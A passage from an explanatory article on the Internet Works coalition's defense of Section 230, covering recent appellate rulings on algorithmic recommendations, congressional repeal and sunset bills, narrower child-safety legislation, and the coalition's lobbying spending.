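The industry replies that publishing other people's words can be expressive and still be protected by Section 230. The First Amendment keeps the state from interfering with a newspaper's selection of readers' letters, but the letters are still the readers' words, and online Section 230 protects the site that publishes them. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) defends the same conclusion. The history of the law also supports it. *Moody* treated removing posts as expressive too, so if a site lost its protection by making expressive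 choices, a site that moderated would be treated as the publisher of its users' posts, as Prodigy was in 1995.

I find this reply convincing for most claims, such as defamation, where the harm comes from what a user wrote.

The argument is weaker where the plaintiff objects to the recommendation itself, such as TikTok's choice to show a choking video to a ten-year-old. The coalition can still answer that the recommendation would have done no harm without the video. But after the Pinterest passage, it can no longer easily deny that the recommendation carries the site's own message. Internet Works cited Section 230 in the *Moody* brief only for a definition and did not explain how its two positions fit together.

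*Taamneh* raises a similar tension. The companies won that case partly because their algorithms treated ISIS's posts like any others. Seven months later, the coalition insisted that moderation and curation do not "mechanically and mindlessly" rearrange posts. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a site may set rules that reflect its values and still know nothing about a particular video. But plaintiffs are likely to quote a company's claims of editorial judgment against it in later cases.

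### Other courts after *Anderson*

The Fourth Circuit, which had decided *Zeran*, took the coalition's side in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The plaintiff was the daughter of Clementa Pinckney, a pastor and one of the nine people Dylann Roof murdered at a Charleston church in 2015. She alleged that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalize Roof by feeding him racist material. The court held that Section 230 barred her claims because arranging and sorting content is integral to publishing, and a newspaper is still a publisher when it arranges articles to attract readers. The Supreme Court declined to review the case, which left the disagreement with the Third Circuit in place but did not endorse the Fourth Circuit's ruling.

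*Patterson v. Meta* (2025) arose from the racist murder of ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022. Survivors and victims' relatives argued that social media companies had designed addictive products that radicalized the gunman. The defendants included Reddit and Discord, both of which had joined Internet Works. A New York appeals court voted three to two to dismiss the claims.

The *Patterson* majority also answered *Anderson* directly, reasoning that Section 230 protects recommendations if they are third-party content and the First Amendment protects them if they are the platform's own speech. The majority called this a "heads I win, tails you lose" proposition for the companies. The argument shows that a plaintiff can get past Section 230 and still lose, but it goes too far as a general rule because the First Amendment does not protect all speech, and a newspaper, for example,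 can still be liable for its own libels.

In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Meta in *Doe 1*, a suit by two Rohingya women from Myanmar. They alleged that Facebook's algorithm had promoted hateful posts because such posts kept people on the site, and that this had contributed to attacks on their villages. The court held that it was bound by *Dyroff*, which treats matching users with content as publishing even when they have not asked for that content. It found that *Moody* had not clearly overruled *Dyroff*.

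The outcome matched the coalition's position, but all three judges said their court had read Section 230 too broadly. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, endorsed *Anderson* and urged the full court to reconsider its precedents on recommendations. Nelson agreed that the court should revisit them, but preferred to wait for a case about a modern, personalized algorithm. He understood this one to concern a cruder system from 2009. He also thought the women's product-liability claims would probably fail even without Section 230, because Facebook may not be a "product."

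Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, objected that the trial court had not relied on Section 230. It had dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs filed it too late. The plaintiffs asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and Law360 reported in June, in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, that Meta was opposing the request.

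### A defense to liability

The Ninth Circuit's next major ruling concerned when a company can appeal. In thousands of lawsuits, states, school districts and individuals accuse Meta and other companies of designing services that addict and harm young people. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some claims but let others proceed. Meta appealed without waiting for a trial.

In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on August 10, three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously held that Section 230 provides only a defense to liability, not immunity from suit. Meta had to show such immunity to appeal before the case ended. Federal courts normally make parties wait until then, with a narrow exception for rulings that a later appeal could not correct, such as the denial of a right not to face trial at all.

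Meta's best textual argument relied on a sentence in Section 230 stating that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws. The court read the sentence as a rule about which law prevails when state and federal law conflict. It pointed out that Congress has been much more explicit elsewhere, as in an antitrust statute that grants a right not to bear "the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial." The judges admitted that their court had sometimes described Section 230 as immunity from suit, but said it had used the phrase loosely and had never decided the point. The Tenth Circuit, the only other federal appeals court to have squarely addressed the question, had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

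Defenders of Section 230 strongly criticized the ruling. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) presented it as the latest in several years of decisions that had weakened the law. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) said that services "big and small" would find it harder to end lawsuits early.

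That is true when a trial judge wrongly refuses to dismiss a case, since the company may now have to go through a trial before it can appeal. But judges can still dismiss cases at the start, and a company can still ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early. The judge had refused Meta's request for such permission over a previous group of claims. The added risk matters most to companies that cannot easily pay for a trial, which is the coalition's usual concern.

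The court did not decide whether Section 230 covers the features at issue in the lawsuits. EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs, makes the same point in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) and welcomes the result. The court also refused to delay the first trial. The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) reported that jury selection would begin in Oakland two days later.

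Several companies with ties to the coalition have a direct stake in the litigation. The Ninth Circuit listed Snap, Discord and Roblox among the defendants, although only Meta and TikTok had appealed. Internet Works was not among the outside groups that the opinion listed as having filed briefs.

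## Lobbying Congress against repeal and reform

While judges disagreed about how far Section 230 reaches, members of Congress from both parties proposed ending it. Internet Works opposes repeal but does not insist that the law stay unchanged. In an early 2025 interview, its director, Peter Chandler, said that any reform should target a specific harm and minimize unintended consequences.

### The cost of being sued

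The coalition's main argument to lawmakers is about the cost of litigation. In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins, so early dismissal under Section 230 can save a website a lot of money even in a case it would have won anyway.

Suppose a former employee writes on Glassdoor that a manager stole wages, and the manager sues Glassdoor. Under Section 230, the company can ask for dismissal at once because it did not write the review. Without Section 230, Glassdoor might have to show that the accusation was true, that it was only an opinion, or that the company was not at fault for publishing it. The employee and the manager would have most of the evidence, and Glassdoor would have to pay lawyers to get it.

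Internet Works signed a letter making this argument on March 8, 2023, two weeks after the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez*. The letter was addressed to Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican. The subcommittee was holding a hearing that day on the case and on reform. The 37 other signers included R Street (2023), the American Civil Liberties Union, and two of the coalition's founders, Patreon and the Wikimedia Foundation. They argued that most sites would host less user content, or none, because of the "high price tag" of defending a lawsuit, even one they won.

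The signers gave no figure for that price and no estimate of how many more people would sue. The direction of the effect is easy to believe, but without those numbers the claim about "the vast majority of sites" is an unsupported prediction. Section 230 also does not always keep legal costs low. Reddit and Discord had to go to an appeals court to escape the lawsuit over the Buffalo shooting, and the Ninth Circuit's August 2026 decision will make some early appeals impossible.

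A common objection is that websites would still have the First Amendment without Section 230. Lake County News' *Law that built the internet turns 30* cites a 2024 report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, on the difference between the two protections. Section 230 covers a site whether or not the user's post is unlawful, but under the First Amendment a court must first examine whether the Constitution protects the post. That takes longer, and a site that hosts a libelous post could lose.

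### Rules for different communities

In March 2021, on the eve of a House committee hearing about disinformation on the largest platforms, Internet Works sent Congress a message about content moderation. Eggerton's *Reddit, Etsy, Others Defend Sec. 230* reported that the coalition acknowledged the harm that misinformation and extremism do online, but said there was no "one size fits all" way to moderate and that the law's flexibility let companies "tackle the harms that are unique to their platforms." It asked Congress not to write rules for Facebook, Google and Twitter that would have unintended consequences for everyone else.

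The coalition's members face different problems. Etsy has to deal with counterfeit goods, Tripadvisor with fake reviews, and Nextdoor with quarrels between neighbors. A law requiring all three to follow the procedures of a large social network would not suit any of them well.

This is a better argument against detailed moderation rules than against repeal, because repeal would not tell any site how to moderate. The First Amendment would still protect many decisions to remove posts, as the coalition had argued in *Moody*. But a site could lose protection for the posts it leaves up. The signers of the 2023 letter expected some sites to screen posts in advance or delete any post that drew a complaint, and others to moderate less to avoid responsibility.

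The prospect of less moderation depends on courts returning to the reasoning in *Stratton Oakmont*, the 1995 ruling that treated Prodigy as a publisher because it removed some posts. But that was a trial court's decision, and judges have had little occasion since 1996 to work out what a website owes to people its users injure. They might instead adopt a rule closer to the one for bookshops, and sites would then face the pressure to delete posts on demand that worried the court in *Zeran*. Companies would operate for years without knowing which rule applied, and firms with small legal departments would find that uncertainty hard to manage.

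### Whether "Middle Tech" is small

Chandler calls the members "Middle Tech" and complains that policymakers treat the technology industry as a monolith. Aaron Schur, Yelp's general counsel, told Axios in 2024 that people discussing the effects of legislation were "talking about Big Tech" and that the association offered a counterweight. Axios added that the largest companies also want to keep Section 230 but are much more willing to accept changes because they have the resources to cope.

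Senator Ron Wyden, the Democrat who wrote the law with Christopher Cox, also describes it as a measure for small companies. He told a Cato Institute event in February 2026 that he and Cox had wanted to protect startups. "The big guys can always take care of themselves," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *Internet under fire* (2026).

Few of Internet Works' best-known members are small. Reddit, Pinterest, eBay and Expedia are large, publicly traded companies with their own lawyers, and they can afford a motion to dismiss and probably a trial. This is a difficulty for the association when it speaks of small firms closing, because it is mostly describing companies outside its membership.

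The association can reply that the same lawsuit costs a company with a tenth of Meta's revenue as much as it costs Meta, and so takes a larger share of the smaller company's budget. A site's exposure to lawsuits also depends more on how much its users write than on how much it earns, and Reddit's users write a great deal.

That reply is reasonable, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the coalition draws. If the cost to startups were the only problem with reform, Congress could exempt them. Several of the association's members would be too large for such an exemption and would have to compete with giants that could more easily afford to comply. The argument about competition therefore concerns mid-sized companies. It gives Congress a reason to set any threshold carefully, but it does not show that companies of eBay's size should have the same protection as a hobbyist's forum.

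### People without a remedy

Critics begin with people who were badly hurt and could not hold the service involved liable. *Sunset Section 230 Introduced*, by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an advocacy group, lists several. One girl was trafficked for a year by a stranger she had met on Instagram. A court sentenced him to 40 years in prison, but Instagram was not held liable. In another case, a convicted predator used Snapchat to exploit a 12-year-old girl. She sued Snap, one of the coalition's founders.

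Republican Senator Lindsey Graham cites such cases to argue that the law should no longer protect an industry that earns billions from advertising. He said it was "past time" for people harmed by these "behemoths" to have "their day in court" (Office of Sen. Lindsey Graham, 2025). Computer scientist Jaron Lanier and political scientist Allison Stanger object to the business model itself. They describe algorithmic amplification as "a product, not a public service," and want Congress to replace Section 230 with a law that holds companies responsible for demonstrable harm from their algorithms.

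Defenders of Section 230 answer that victims can still sue the person who hurt them, and that prosecutors can still charge a website under federal criminal law. But suing the offender doesn't help much if they are anonymous or have no money, and a criminal conviction may not pay for a victim's care. A better answer is that victims could still lose without Section 230, as the relatives in *Taamneh* did.

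Repeal would also reach far beyond the cases its supporters describe. It would let a trafficking victim sue Instagram, but it would also expose Tripadvisor to suits over hotel reviews. Billy Easley, who leads public policy work at Reddit, made this point at the Cato event when he asked Congress not to use "the sledgehammer of 230 repeal when a scalpel will suffice." The injuries are a strong reason to change the law, but they do not justify removing it for every kind of claim. The coalition's preference for tailored reform fits that conclusion if the coalition is willing to support a bill that would let such victims sue.

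### The 2024 sunset draft

Some lawmakers have tried to force a negotiation by putting an end date on Section 230. In December 2020, as the coalition was starting, Graham introduced a bill to set one. Wyrich reported in *Internet companies join together to warn Congress about messing with Section 230* that the bill would have repealed the law in two years unless Congress acted first. The bill lapsed a few weeks later when that Congress ended.

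The idea of ending Section 230 returned in May 2024 with more powerful sponsors. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, released a draft bill that would have ended the law after December 31, 2025. They said they wanted to get the large technology companies to negotiate. Reason reported that Pallone, at a hearing on the draft, rejected "Big Tech's constant scare tactics" and said that reform would not "break the internet."

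Much of the organized opposition came from groups other than Internet Works:

- The Association of Research Libraries (2024) and nine other organizations, including the Wikimedia Foundation, wrote that the heaviest costs would fall on those without the resources for "a flood of content-based lawsuits."
- NetChoice (2024) sent a letter with three other signers, who warned of less competition and less freedom to speak online.
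- TechFreedom's *Proposal to Sunset Section 230 Threatens a Free and Open Internet* describes a letter from the think tank and a group of legal scholars, who called it reckless to end the law without a plan for replacing it.
- Kate Tummarello, who runs Engine, a nonprofit that works with startups, testified at the hearing. Tummarello (2024), in *Testimony of Kate Tummarello*, defended the law as one that works for platforms of all types and sizes.

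Internet Works did not sign the library association's letter or NetChoice's. It had no executive director at the time. Laura Bisesto, who chaired its board, had said in February of that year that members would visit the committees responsible for Section 230, so the group may have made its case in private. The draft lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, a year before it would have ended the law.

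### The repeal bills of 2025 and 2026

Graham and Dick Durbin, the second-ranking Democrat in the Senate, prepared another attempt in early 2025. That March, Chandler told Axios that Internet Works had been meeting with lawmakers and the White House (*Section 230 debate creeps back into this Congress*, 2025). He said that people at the White House meeting had recognized that President Trump's promise to restore free speech online "doesn't have to be contrary to protecting Section 230."

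Trump had tried to get rid of the law in his first term, so this was a sensible approach. His own social network, Truth Social, now relies on Section 230, as does Elon Musk's X. But Chandler has given the only account of the meeting, and the White House declined to say whether it supported Graham and Durbin. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, said on the day of the Axios report that repeal was up to Congress but that the commission had a role in interpreting the law. It is debatable whether the commission has that power.

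In the early 2025 interview, Chandler also said he was surprised that some policymakers wanted to upend Section 230, and compared doing so to unilateral disarmament in a global technology race. Three proposals in the 2025–26 Congress would upend the law.

Representative Jimmy Patronis, a Florida Republican, introduced the PROTECT Act, which would repeal Section 230 immediately. Of the proposals, it is the harshest for mid-sized companies, which would have no time to change their products or insurance.

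Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, released a House bill in December 2025 that she presented as a reform of Section 230, but Techdirt argued that it was a repeal.

Durbin and Graham introduced their Sunset Section 230 Act on December 18, 2025. The bill would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, according to the Office of Sen. Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025). Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that opposes repeal, says in *With 230 repeal bill, Dems target 2026 as year online protest organizing* (2025) that the Senate and House legislation would end the law by the end of 2026. That is wrong for the Senate bill, because its two years would start only when it became law.

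The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* lists five Republican and five Democratic sponsors, including Blumenthal and Hawley, the senators who received the joint letter in 2023.

Durbin said the bill would "force Big Tech to come to the table," and that if the companies refused, it would open the courts to their victims. For the coalition, the flaw in this strategy is that a deadline puts the most pressure on the companies least able to survive the loss of Section 230, while Google and Meta could wait and would have the most influence over any replacement. Chandler has asked for companies "of all shapes and sizes" to be included in such talks. Supporters of a sunset can answer that years of requests have produced only one amendment, FOSTA, and that companies have no reason to bargain while the law still protects them.

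Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. Unless it does so before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Even Blumenthal seemed to prioritize another bill. When Medill News Service asked about the Sunset Act's chances in committee, he said he would like the Kids Online Safety Act to reach the Senate floor because it had stronger bipartisan support.

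### Narrower bills

Bills about children have advanced further in Congress than the repeal bills, and they test the coalition's claim that it accepts tailored reform. The STOP CSAM Act would let victims sue platforms that knowingly host child sexual abuse material and would require large technology companies to report on safety every year. Hawley, who drafted it with Durbin, told Medill that it "pierces the 230 immunity shield" and that the Judiciary Committee had approved it unanimously.

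The bill looks much like the reform Chandler described, since it addresses one grave harm and leaves most of Section 230 in place. Internet Works and its outside lobbying firm, Lot Sixteen, both reported lobbying on the bill in the second quarter of 2026. Neither stated in its disclosures whether it supported the bill, opposed it or wanted changes. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Internet Works* lists the 2023 version among the bills that the coalition's earlier lobbyists worked on, along with the EARN IT Act (another Graham bill on child sexual abuse material) and a previous version of the Kids Online Safety Act.

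The House had passed a package of children's safety bills by late June 2026, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that a competing Senate measure stood in the way. In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and AI chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless." In mid-November, Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026) reported that senators still hoped to pass online safety legislation through the annual defense bill, which they expected to take up before the new Congress arrived.

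Artificial intelligence raises a separate question because Section 230 covers only information that someone else provides. Wyden said at the Cato event that the law should not protect AI companies from claims over content they generate. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, warned there that a blanket exclusion could also remove protection for AI that ranks, sorts or lightly edits other people's posts. Her concern is relevant to the coalition because many of its members rank posts. Internet Works reports lobbying on AI in general. In the 2025 interview, Chandler asked for room to innovate and criticized calls for a pause in development, but did not address liability for what an AI system writes.

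### What the lobbying costs

Siviq, a database of nonprofit tax filings, reproduces an Internet Works return labeled 2025. The association took in $1.14 million that year and spent $1.07 million. It paid $351,379 in lobbying fees, plus a base salary of $334,388 to Chandler, who also lobbies. Its largest contractors were Lot Sixteen, paid $262,500 for advocacy and lobbying, and Runway Strategies, a Washington lobbying firm, paid $120,250.

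Internet Works named 16 bills in the technology section of its report for April to June 2026, but not the Sunset Act. The omission is weak evidence about its priorities, since any work against the bill could fall under the report's general entry for Section 230. By contrast, another organization cited the Sunset Act by name and number when it disclosed its support for the bill, according to Congress.wiki's *Lobbying Activities*. Internet Works also reported contacting the White House and the Federal Communications Commission, where Carr could try to narrow Section 230 without a vote in Congress.

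Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, calculated that eight of the largest technology companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about 200 times the association's lobbying fees. The actual gap between the two sides of the industry is smaller, because many of the coalition's members also pay their own lobbyists.
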